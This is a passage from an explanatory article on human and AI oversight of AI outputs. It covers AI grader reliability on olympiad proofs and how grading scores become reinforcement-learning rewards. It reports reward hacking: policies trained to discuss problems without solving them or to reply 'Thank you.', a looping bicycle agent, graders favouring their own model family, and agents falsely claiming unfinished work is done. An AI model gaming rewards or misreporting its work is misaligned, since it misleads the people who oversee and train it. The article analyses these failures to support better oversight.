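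A proof that needs every one of its q steps is much less stable. Any single error can invalidate it, so ρ equals q. The method should take much less work than checking the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than q. It therefore seems better suited to reports that weigh many pieces of evidence than to mathematical proofs, unless the prover can find a more stable way to break the proof down. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim as a precaution, even if it is true.

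The guarantee also assumes that the human verdict in the last round is right and that training leads both models to play well. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error that an earlier definition of stability caused in the main theorem.

### Where to spend human attention

Checking everything quickly is a poor use of people's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and making sure borderline cases got a fair grade.

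For a long AI output, it makes sense to start with the parts that the conclusion depends on. In the supplier run, a reviewer with five minutes should check the two prices first, then the contract date. The next parts to check are those where the AI grader has low confidence, if a trial has shown that people grade such cases better than the AI does. A second reviewer is most useful when the score is close to the pass mark, because a small difference can then change the decision.

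People should also check a random sample of the parts that the AI grader confidently accepted, because otherwise nobody will see its confident mistakes. If 2% of those are wrong, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95). Hidden items with known errors, like the exam boards' pre-marked answers, would show how many errors the reviewers miss.

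Reviewers should usually record their own verdict before they see the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest this order but didn't test it. The experts in Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact* study worked this way, and their labels became more accurate after they saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. But no comparison group saw the AI's verdicts from the start, so we can't tell from that study whether the order mattered. After recording a verdict, reviewers could look at the AI's quotations and sources before reading its conclusion. They could also wait until they have recorded a verdict to read a critic's list of faults, which can then add problems they missed without influencing their first reading.

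Asking reviewers for a verdict both before and after they see the AI's opinion takes longer than showing them everything at once, so it is best kept for the parts that matter most. The overseer can then compare the two verdicts to count how often the AI's opinion led a reviewer to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer. The overseer should repeat this count as reviewers gain experience, since help that improves a beginner's verdicts can make an experienced reviewer's worse.

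## How reliable AI graders are

AI help improves a reviewer's verdicts only if the AI is a good enough grader. Proofs are a good test of AI graders because experts routinely give them partial credit and olympiads use a common scale from 0 to 7, so researchers can compare an AI grader's mark directly with an expert's.

### The 2025 USAMO

Early results for AI graders were poor. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had eleven models attempt each of the six 2025 USAMO problems four times. Two experts marked every solution. Three models then marked the same solutions using a marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample evaluation. The totals are out of 42.

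| Who wrote the solutions | Experts | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 18.7 | 17.5 | 9.4 |

When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them about 22 times as many points as the experts did. Ratios exaggerate the error when the correct total is close to zero, but o3-mini's scores were also 14 points too high on average. It ranked QwQ first of the eleven models, while the experts ranked it near the bottom. o4-mini's scores were much closer to the experts', but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, awarding them 41.3% more points.

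### What a marking scheme adds

Ma and colleagues built a larger test, ProofBench, from 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 olympiad problems. Experts marked the proofs using schemes like the USAMO one described earlier. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The researchers then tried six models as graders and varied what each one could see. The best was o3.

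| What o3 had besides the problem and the proof | Average error, in points | Within one point of the experts | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped all six models more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme increased the average error for every model except o3, usually slightly. Accuracy fell when o3 used a different scheme from the experts'. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the grader and the experts sharing a scheme, so an overseer should expect less benefit from a scheme no expert has used.

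Without either document, o3 overscored the weakest proofs, those worth 0 to 2 points, by an average of 1.7 points. It scored strong proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with both documents. Evidently, it could distinguish good proofs from bad ones to some extent but could not judge how much progress a proof had made.

ProofGrader, the finished grader, takes the median score from five o3 runs, each given both documents. Its average error is 0.926 points, compared with 0.98 for a single run, so repetition helped only a little.

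Ma and colleagues also had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. The proofs ProofGrader rated highest earned an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for those a pass/fail grader chose. Always choosing the best proof would have earned 4.62. Some of ProofGrader's advantage probably comes from its marking scheme rather than its finer scale, since a grader using the 0-to-7 scale without a scheme also did much worse. ProofGrader also beat a tournament in which o3 compared every pair of proofs, even though that takes 120 comparisons per problem.

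Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, got similar results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model was given only the problem and the proof, its agreement with human marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.36 on one set of olympiad solutions and 0.43 on another. In the RefGrader workflow, the model sorts known correct solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof being graded. It then breaks a solution from that group into main steps, divides seven points among them, and grades the proof. The best versions reached a kappa of about 0.72 on both sets. Using a matching reference solution without a marking scheme gave only 0.42 and 0.55. Averaging repeated runs of the simple grader brought no consistent gain, so extra computing doesn't explain the improvement.

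The simple grader was already good at separating complete proofs from the rest. It had trouble grading partial progress and almost never gave a mark below 3.

### Errors planted in good proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems and added mistakes that should lose a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

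The study covered 20 models. The best kappa was 0.69 with the reference solution and marking scheme and 0.53 without them. These are the results for single attempts by some of the models, with thinking turned on for both DeepSeek models.

| Grader | Kappa with both documents | Kappa without | Bias with both documents | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.34 | −0.50 | −1.38 |
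| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.59 | 0.51 | +0.27 | −0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.39 | +0.98 | −0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.40 | +1.35 | +1.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.26 | +2.83 | +0.91 |

With 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little. But the change in GPT-5's bias is large, and it is in the opposite direction from ProofBench, where GPT-5 gave about a point too many without the documents and only 0.3 too many with them. The type of proof may explain this. A correct solution with a planted error looks very much like the reference solution, so a grader that has the reference may give credit for the resemblance. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't measure a grader's bias on one kind of proof and subtract it from the marks on another.

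Qwen3-8B, a small model, did better without the documents. Ospanov and colleagues found that giving small models a marking scheme leads them to award most of the points on each line.

They also built MABGrader, a method in which the model argues for each of the eight possible marks, judges how fair those arguments are, and then spends more attempts on the marks that look most promising. MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45, the result of a majority vote of 16 ordinary attempts, to 0.63. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. Both models remained well below the experts, and the method needs a reference solution.

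### Good averages and unreliable single marks

An AI grader can rank models well while marking individual proofs badly. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested ProofAutoGrader, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro and uses reference solutions and guidelines. Its average marks for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. But on the 840 individual solutions, it often confused "incorrect" with "partial", which was its most common mistake. This is a serious error for partial credit because it determines whether a failed proof earns any marks.

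Each of those averages covers 30 problems, so random errors mostly cancel out. If a grader is typically off by 2 points on one proof, its average over 30 proofs will be off by about 0.37 points (2/√30). A constant bias also doesn't affect correlation, so a grader that raised every model's average by one point would still correlate perfectly with the experts.

In a harder test, graders had to sort 1,000 solutions into four categories without a reference solution or guidelines. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54% of the time. Luong and colleagues recommend using ProofAutoGrader alongside human checking when individual marks matter.

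### Newer models

Several studies in 2026 tested stronger graders, mostly on other tasks or with simpler verdicts. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared pass/fail decisions on 200 of the proofs from Luong and colleagues' harder test, this time with a reference proof and a rubric. Three cheap open models agreed with people about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at up to a hundredth of the cost. This doesn't show that cheap models can award partial credit, which is harder than deciding whether a proof passes.

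*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the testing platform MathArena graded the 2026 USAMO with a jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When their marks differed by more than one point, each judge saw all three evaluations and tried to settle the difference. The MathArena team still reviewed every solution by hand, and found that small problems in the wording of the marking schemes often misled the judges and caused much of their disagreement with people. An overseer can fix such errors by rewording the marking scheme, without a better model.

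Newer graders can also be too strict. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 was off by an average of 1.34 points on one set of 28 discrete mathematics answers. Prompting it to give partial credit more liberally reduced the average error to 0.98 points.

First Proof's organisers still paid experts to grade research-level proofs by ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three other systems. One organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard, told Scientific American that grading an AI's solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Models stronger than any of these AI graders are now available and may well do better.

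### Why graders go wrong

Fluent, well-organised text can earn credit that its content doesn't deserve. Ma and colleagues inspected ProofGrader's mistakes and found that it rewarded proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure or used sophisticated methods, even when the central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in the explanation. Length can have a similar effect. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, attributes one gap between its GPT-4o judge and human experts to answer length rather than proof quality. Graders also over-score more advanced work. *QEDBench* (2026) reports that frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gave university-level proofs higher marks than experts did.

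A grader may also be unable to finish the proof it is marking. Mahdavi and colleagues point out that being able to solve the problem another way is not enough. To fairly credit an unfinished approach, the grader has to know whether that approach can work and what remains to be done. This helps explain why marking schemes, which state how much each stage is worth, are so useful.

Marking schemes can cause problems when a valid proof takes a different route. Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes marked unconventional but correct solutions too harshly. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to follow the scheme strictly, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.10 points and it began to mark too low. Two weaker models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better with the strict instruction because it limited their tendency to mark too high. *PACE* (2026) handles the problem by judging whether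 a proof is complete separately from scoring it on checkpoints. Its marking schemes for research proofs have 6 to 17 checkpoints with weights adding up to 100, but a proof that takes another valid route can count as complete without passing through them.

Two graders can miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors independently, only 4% will get past both. If they miss the same ones, 20% will get past both, and the graders' agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. Using a grader from the same model family as the writer is particularly risky. Ma and colleagues had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 grade their own and one another's proofs, and each model made its largest grading errors on its own proofs. Gemini gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, while o3 scored its own slightly too low.

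The pattern may persist in newer models. In *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra graded answers by nine models. They gave the same grade 81.2% of the time, and their grades were almost never more than one level apart. Opus gave every model higher grades than Terra did, by 0.057 on average, but by 0.106 for its own answers. Without human grades, it is unclear whether Opus graded its own answers too high or Terra graded them too low.

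Graders of agents' work must also find the answer in the output. Zheng and Hsu (2026), in *Grading the Grader*, checked automatic grades for 153 data analysis tasks, each with a single number as its answer. A simple program looked for the number first, and GPT-4o-mini reread the outputs that failed this check. On the original outputs, the two together accepted only 25 of the 72 correct answers. After the system prompted the agent to state its answer as one number whenever the output was unclear, they accepted 70 of the 72 and no wrong answers. It is often easier to make the agent state its conclusion clearly than to build a grader that can find it.

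### Two errors in 200 steps

Even a fairly accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms on a long output. Suppose that an agent run has 200 steps, two of them wrong, and that a grader catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good steps. On average, it will raise

2 × 0.80 + 198 × 0.05 = 1.6 + 9.9 = 11.5 flags

Suppose an AI grader wrongly flags 5% of good steps. If a faulty 200-step run gets about 11.5 flags on average, only 1.6 of them, or about 14%, mark real errors. A flawless run of the same length would get 10 flags on average, so the number of flags is weak evidence of whether anything is wrong. If each flagged step loses its credit, the faulty run scores about 94% and the flawless one 95%. For at least half of the flags to be real, the grader would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.8% of good steps.

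A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If a second grader with the same error rates rechecks the flagged steps, it will confirm about 1.3 real flags and 0.5 false ones, so 72% of the remaining flags will be real. But the chance of catching each error falls from 80% to 64%. If the second grader is the same model with the same prompt, it will probably confirm many of the false flags. Requiring quoted evidence for each flag, as TrajDebug does, gives the second grader something specific to check.

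### Validating a grader

An overseer can test a grader before relying on it, as follows.

1. Fix the whole set-up, including the model, the prompt, the marking scheme and any reference material, and repeat the validation when any of it changes. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. It can also vary within one piece of work. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), o3-mini agreed with a graduate assistant on every submission for one part of a problem set but on only 33% for another, where two human assistants agreed 93% of the time.
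2. Plant errors in outputs that experts have confirmed are correct, and mix in unaltered copies. Include small slips, gaps in the logic, false premises and deleted steps. The share of planted errors the grader catches and the share of good steps it flags are the two numbers needed for the calculation above.
3. Have two people independently grade a sample of ordinary outputs, because planted errors may differ from natural ones. Compare the AI with each person separately as well as with their agreed mark. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) explains that a majority vote is less noisy than one person's grades, so an AI can agree with the vote more often than people agree with each other without being a better grader.
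4. Compare the grader with a rule that always gives the most common mark. On one of Mahdavi and colleagues' sets of solutions, that rule was within one point of the human mark 56% of the time, while the simple AI grader managed only 32%.
5. Calculate the average bias separately for weak, middling and strong outputs, since a grader that is a point too generous to weak work and a point too harsh on strong work can have no bias overall. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found the lowest agreement in the middle range. Group the outputs by the average of two human marks, because a single low mark is sometimes just a harsh one and would make a fair grader look lenient. Calculate the bias for each model that wrote the outputs too.
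6. Grade some outputs several times. The spread shows how far to trust a single mark, but it doesn't reveal a bias that every run shares. Don't use the grader's stated confidence as a substitute without testing it; the study of undergraduate assignments found it uninformative.
7. Decide which mistakes matter more before combining several graders. Grayzel found that requiring all three cheap models to pass a proof made a pass more trustworthy, while a majority vote let more of the good proofs through.

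A sample needs to be large enough to show that the grader's error rate is acceptable. In Zheng and Hsu's test, none of the 70 answers the grader passed was wrong, but a grader whose passes are wrong about 4% of the time could have produced the same result. To show that the rate is below 1%, an overseer would have to check about 300 passes and find no mistakes.

### Where formal proof checking can replace the grader

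Lean checks whether a proof's reasoning is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what the author intended. Correct Lean code may not even state the main result, as some of OpenAI's papers showed.

Formal checking is less useful for partial credit. Petrov and colleagues call it "overly punitive for mostly correct reasoning", because a minor error can make the checker reject an otherwise valid proof. Lean does let an author mark a gap with a placeholder and continue, so an overseer can see which intermediate results have complete proofs. But the checker can't determine how many points those results deserve, and the unproved one may contain all the difficulty.

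If an AI translates an English proof into Lean and the code passes, the theorem is true, but the original proof could still be wrong because the AI may have fixed a mistake while translating. If the translation fails, the original may still be correct. Formal checking is therefore much more reliable for grading proofs written in Lean than proofs written in English.

Most reports and agent runs depend on facts that no proof checker can supply. In the supplier run, a program could confirm every sum and even block any addition of euros to dollars. It would still accept the agent's total of $50,000, because the agent had recorded all of A's prices as dollars. The grader has to look at the quotation to catch that error.

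## Turning scores into rewards for agents

A wrong score on a finished report misleads whoever reads the score. In training, it also changes what the model writes next. The size of that change depends on the scores of the other outputs for the same prompt.

### What one grading error does

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines an output's advantage in GRPO as its score minus its group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four outputs deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, but the grader gives the first one 0.3 more than it deserves. The group's mean rises from 0.55 to 0.625, so the first output's advantage becomes positive and the third's becomes negative.

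| Output | Deserved score | Advantage | Score given | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.34 | 0.7 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.5 | −1.51 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.45 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 0.7 | +1.34 | 0.7 | +0.90 |

The grader's false credit to the worst output raises the group's mean score from 0.55 to 0.625. Training then reinforces that output as strongly as the best one and discourages the third output, which the grader scored correctly. In this group, the worst and third outputs' scores relative to the mean both change sign once the false credit exceeds 0.2.

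If the grader had scored all four outputs 0.3 too high, the mean would also have risen by 0.3 and the advantages would be the same. Leniency therefore does harm in GRPO only when it favours some outputs, such as those that sound fluent, over others.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify tiny grading errors. If four outputs are equally good and the grader scores one of them 0.01 too high, that output's advantage is 1.73, which is more than the best output earned in the table. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a minimum divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the advantage would be 0.075. Developers could also have the grader score the same output twice to see how much the score changes, then skip groups whose scores differ by less than that.

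### Rubric scores as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions. Their basic reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. A pitfall is a mistake, and a response earns the weight by avoiding it.

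That last rule can reward doing nothing. Suppose the rubric for the supplier task has two essential criteria (recommending supplier B and comparing full costs in one currency), one important criterion (checking both delivery times) and one pitfall (giving a wrong contract date). The weights add up to 3.6. The supplier run earns only the 0.7 for delivery times and scores 0.19, while a blank page avoids the pitfall and scores 0.25. If both were in the same group, training would favour the blank page. Giving credit for avoiding pitfalls only to responses that attempt the task would fix this.

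The model learned more when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 than when the reward was a weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of ratings on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, and they warn that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle".

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
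| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Using the reference answer alone achieved about two thirds of the best method's gain. A rubric seems to help mainly because it contains its writer's knowledge, though breaking that knowledge into criteria also helped. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench, so the trained model may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Accuracy also rose, but by much less, on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's preferences hardly matter.

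The same kind of reward can cover everything an agent does. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to score each run on the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, and the safety and helpfulness of the final response. Programs checked every criterion except whether the agent had refused. Training with this rubric lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety tests from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simple rule that rewarded refusing harmful requests and calling only safe tools. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the difference was small, with a risk score of 24.8% for the rubric and 26.4% for the simple rule.

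### One score for a whole run

GRPO normally gives every word the model wrote in an output the same advantage. If the supplier run scores below its group's mean, training discourages opening the quotations and checking the delivery times as much as it discourages misreading the euros.

Over many runs, some of this unfairness cancels out. Suppose half the runs misread the euros and score 0, and the other half convert them and score 1. Every run opens the quotations, so training makes that step more likely as often as less likely. Only the failed runs misread the euros, so training always makes that mistake less likely. A single score per run can therefore be enough to train the right behavior, but it takes many runs, and some of them have to succeed.

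Early in training, few agent runs succeed. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled runs on long tasks from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They found that 96.5% of the runs failed and 85.6% of the groups of runs contained no success at all, so the model would have learned nothing from those groups with a pass/fail reward. Yet human annotators and an AI judge found that 72.2% of the actions in failed runs were still useful in some way, such as being a valid operation or making some progress on the task.

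Step rewards could use that information, but labels for an agent's steps are hard to get. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that sampling continuations from each step, which works in mathematics, is impractical once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. They instead compare a trained model with an earlier version of itself:

step score = β × log(probability of the action in the trained model / its probability in the earlier model)

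Here β is a constant from training. An action scores highly if training made it more likely. The paper used these scores to choose between runs, predict failures and locate errors, but not to train a model. If the original reward had favoured bad actions, these scores would favour them too.

### Crediting research steps for new evidence

A rubric for a finished report can also show which research steps were useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, keep a separate list of the evidence found so far for each rubric item. When the agent opens a web page, an AI judge compares the page with each list and gives 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support or 0.5 for valuable new evidence. The step's credit is the sum over the K items, up to a maximum of 1:

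credit = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K

A search earns the credit of the pages it led the agent to open. It also earns 0.1 for each rubric item that the snippets of its unopened results support. The credits go through the same kind of calculation as GRPO scores, using the mean and standard deviation of all the research steps in the group. The two advantages are then added:

advantage of a research step = advantage of the whole run + advantage of the step

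The final report gets only the advantage of the whole run.

In the supplier task, opening A's quotation would earn credit towards the cost comparison, and opening it again would earn nothing. Without this memory of what had already earned credit, the trained agent's average score on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points. Leaving the whole run's advantage out of the research steps lowered the average by 2.3 points. Passing some of each step's credit back to earlier steps also lowered the scores, so the details of the method matter about as much as the decision to use step credit.

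### Scoring what each action changed

TRCA needs no AI judge during training. Before training starts, a language model writes three lists of items for each type of task: evidence an action might reveal, operations it might complete, and ways it might be invalid. The software then checks what changed after each action and calculates

step reward = 0.2 × (points for all items the action meets, with invalid actions counting against it) + 0.8 × (points for useful items that no earlier action had met)

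The second part stops an agent from earning most of its points by repeating itself. The first part still helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on household tasks in a text-based simulator, the success rate fell from 92.0% to 88.3% when they used only the second part. To get a step's advantage, they add up the rewards from that step to the end of the run, including the reward for success, and compare the total with the totals for steps taken in similar situations. They then add the advantage of the whole run.

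Neither TRCA nor Dr.Credit would directly penalise the misread euros. Dr.Credit scores the information that a tool returns, regardless of how the agent then uses it, and TRCA penalises only actions that the environment can't carry out. Both methods reward progress, and bad reasoning is penalised only through the final score. An overseer who wants training to target a specific mistake would still need a person or program to find it.

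### Step labels that count only after success

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, train a model on mathematics in two stages. If fewer than half of the model's attempts at a problem succeed, the first stage adds a chain of easier sub-questions with known answers. The reward is

0.5 × (share of sub-questions answered correctly before the first mistake) + 0.5 if every answer, including the final one, is right

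A model that gets the first, second and fourth of four sub-questions right earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25. The fourth answer earns nothing because it comes after the first error, which matches the convention of judging only up to that point. This keeps the model from earning points for lucky guesses late in the chain.

The second stage returns to the original problems and uses step labels. A wrong final answer scores 0. For a right one, an AI judge labels each step useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error, and the reward is

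(share of useful steps) × (a penalty factor for the other steps) × (a penalty factor for length)

No wrong answer can outscore a right one, however good its steps look. But the model learns nothing from failures with these labels, so the first stage has to raise the success rate beforehand. When Liu and colleagues mixed the two rewards from the start, average accuracy was 61.0% instead of 66.4%.

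### Adding step rewards or taking the lowest

Once each step has a reward, developers have to combine the rewards into one score for the whole run. Suppose a correct step earns 1 and a fatal error earns −1. Adding the rewards gives a seven-step run with one fatal error a score of 6 − 1 = 5, while a correct three-step run gets 3. Using the lowest step reward instead gives the run with the error −1 and the correct run 1. Averaging also ranks the correct run higher in this example, but one fatal error barely lowers the average of a long run.

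Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that does this with normalised step rewards. If the fatal error is the fourth of the seven steps, its credit before subtracting any baseline is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2, because the rewards for the good steps after it outweigh its penalty.

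*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every step up to and including the worst one the lowest reward in the run, and every later step 0. In the example, the first four steps get −1 and the last three get 0. The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with a process reward model trained on PRM800K, the dataset of human step labels.

When step rewards were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates. The process reward model had given high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem, so the policy learned to discuss problems without solving them. By update 80, its average score on five tests was about 30, down from 39.5 at the start. When the minimum step reward was used instead, training was stable for more than 200 updates. Around update 270, the step rewards rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, because the policy had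 learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." Giving the policy the usual reward for correct final answers on about a tenth of the problems prevented this.

The minimum also has drawbacks. Like a product of verdicts, it magnifies grading mistakes, because one wrongly failed step sets the score for the whole run. It also ignores repairs, and agents repair many of their own errors. A run in which the agent misreads the euros and later corrects them gets the same score as one in which it never notices. Anyone using this rule for agents should therefore exclude repaired errors before taking the minimum.

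### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewards for progress can distract a model from the task. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for moving towards its goal. It learned to ride in a loop, because it earned a reward on each approach and received no penalty for riding away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent the change in potential at each step:

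extra reward = Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

If future rewards count for less than immediate ones, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor. The bicycle would lose as much reward by riding away as it gains by riding back, so a loop would gain nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged in any environment. Any other extra reward, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, may change the best policy unless the environment has some special property.

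In the supplier task, the potential could be 0 at the start, 0.2 once the agent has opened the quotations, 0.4 once it has put the costs in one currency, and 0 again when the run ends. An agent that does both earns 0.2 twice and loses 0.4 at the end. One that stops after opening the quotations earns 0.2 and loses 0.2 at the end. The extra rewards total 0 either way, so the runs' total rewards differ only by their final scores. They only give the learner earlier feedback that its steps are promising.

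Rubric points usually fail this condition because the agent keeps them when the run ends. For example, the second part of TRCA's step reward is the change in a potential that measures how many useful items the agent has covered. TRCA never subtracts these points at the end, so their total depends on the final coverage.

Adding rubric points to the reward for success can make a worse plan more attractive. Suppose success is worth 1, a bold plan succeeds 30% of the time and earns 0.1 in rubric points, and a cautious plan succeeds 5% of the time but earns 0.5 in rubric points. The cautious plan earns more on average, 0.55 against 0.40, even though it is worse at the task. Making the rubric points small compared with the reward for success reduces this risk. The problem disappears if meeting the rubric is itself the goal, as it may be for a research report.

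In GRPO, potential-based rewards don't change the whole-run advantages if every run for a prompt gets the same extra total, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. The extra rewards can then help only if training also gives separate credit to steps. Training may also settle on a worse policy, because the proof for potential-based rewards concerns only which policy is best.

### Whether step rewards beat outcome rewards

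The table compares models trained with a reward for the outcome alone to models trained with step rewards. Besides TRCA, Zhang and colleagues tested GraphGPO, HCAPO and GiGPO, three earlier methods that estimate credit for steps. All the models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Test | Outcome reward only | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.Credit | Research tasks, average of four benchmarks | 58.2 | 61.7 |
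| TRCA | Simulated household tasks | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| TRCA | Simulated online shopping | 75.0% | 83.8% |
| GraphGPO | Simulated online shopping | 75.0% | 80.3% |
| HCAPO | Simulated online shopping | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| GiGPO | Simulated online shopping | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Minimum, step rewards alone | Mathematics, average of five tests | 48.3% | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus answers to a tenth of the problems | Mathematics, average of five tests | 48.3% | 53.3% |

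Step rewards helped in most of these comparisons, but not reliably. HCAPO and GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO at shopping, including with a smaller model (68.5% and 65.0% against 71.4%). Both clearly beat it on the household tasks, so the same way of assigning credit can evidently suit one environment and not another.

Some of the gains also come mostly from a single test or from something other than the step labels. In the last row, the AMC23 test accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points, because accuracy on it rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, though the combination also won with two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points. In *SCOPE-RL*, average accuracy rose from 55.8% with outcome rewards to 66.4%, but the sub-questions had already raised it to 65.9%. The step labels added only 0.5 points, or 2.4 with a different set of training problems.

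All these comparisons come from researchers who had developed a step method of their own and probably put more effort into tuning it than the outcome-only version. Cheng and colleagues also note that the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

Outcome rewards can work well if the score is detailed. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. An AI grader used a marking scheme to give each complete proof a mark from 0 to 7, and individual steps got no rewards. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, a test of olympiad proofs, and 57%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score, when extra software let it reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem. The model had first learned from proofs by a much larger one, and the researchers didn't try step rewards,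 so the result shows only that step rewards aren't necessary.

Step rewards may also help mainly in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. Uesato and colleagues had found years earlier that training on steps improved the reasoning more than the answers. In *SCOPE-RL*, the step labels shortened the average solution from 6,948 tokens to 5,815 and raised the share of steps that an AI judged useful from 60.7% to 64.5%. Step rewards can also shorten training. Cheng and colleagues' models needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy. Dr.Credit's training took 14.9% less time than plain GRPO, even with the extra grading, because its agent learned to finish its research in fewer steps.

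It makes sense to start with a detailed outcome score and add step rewards when runs are long, successes are rare, and a program or a reliable grader can check the steps. The outcome score should stay in the reward because removing it hurt both Dr.Credit and the mathematics models.

### Rewarding an agent for admitting that work is unfinished

An agent that can't finish a task can say so or falsely claim to have finished. Under pass/fail grading, it scores 0 if it admits the failure and also 0 if the grader catches the false claim, so it risks nothing by lying.

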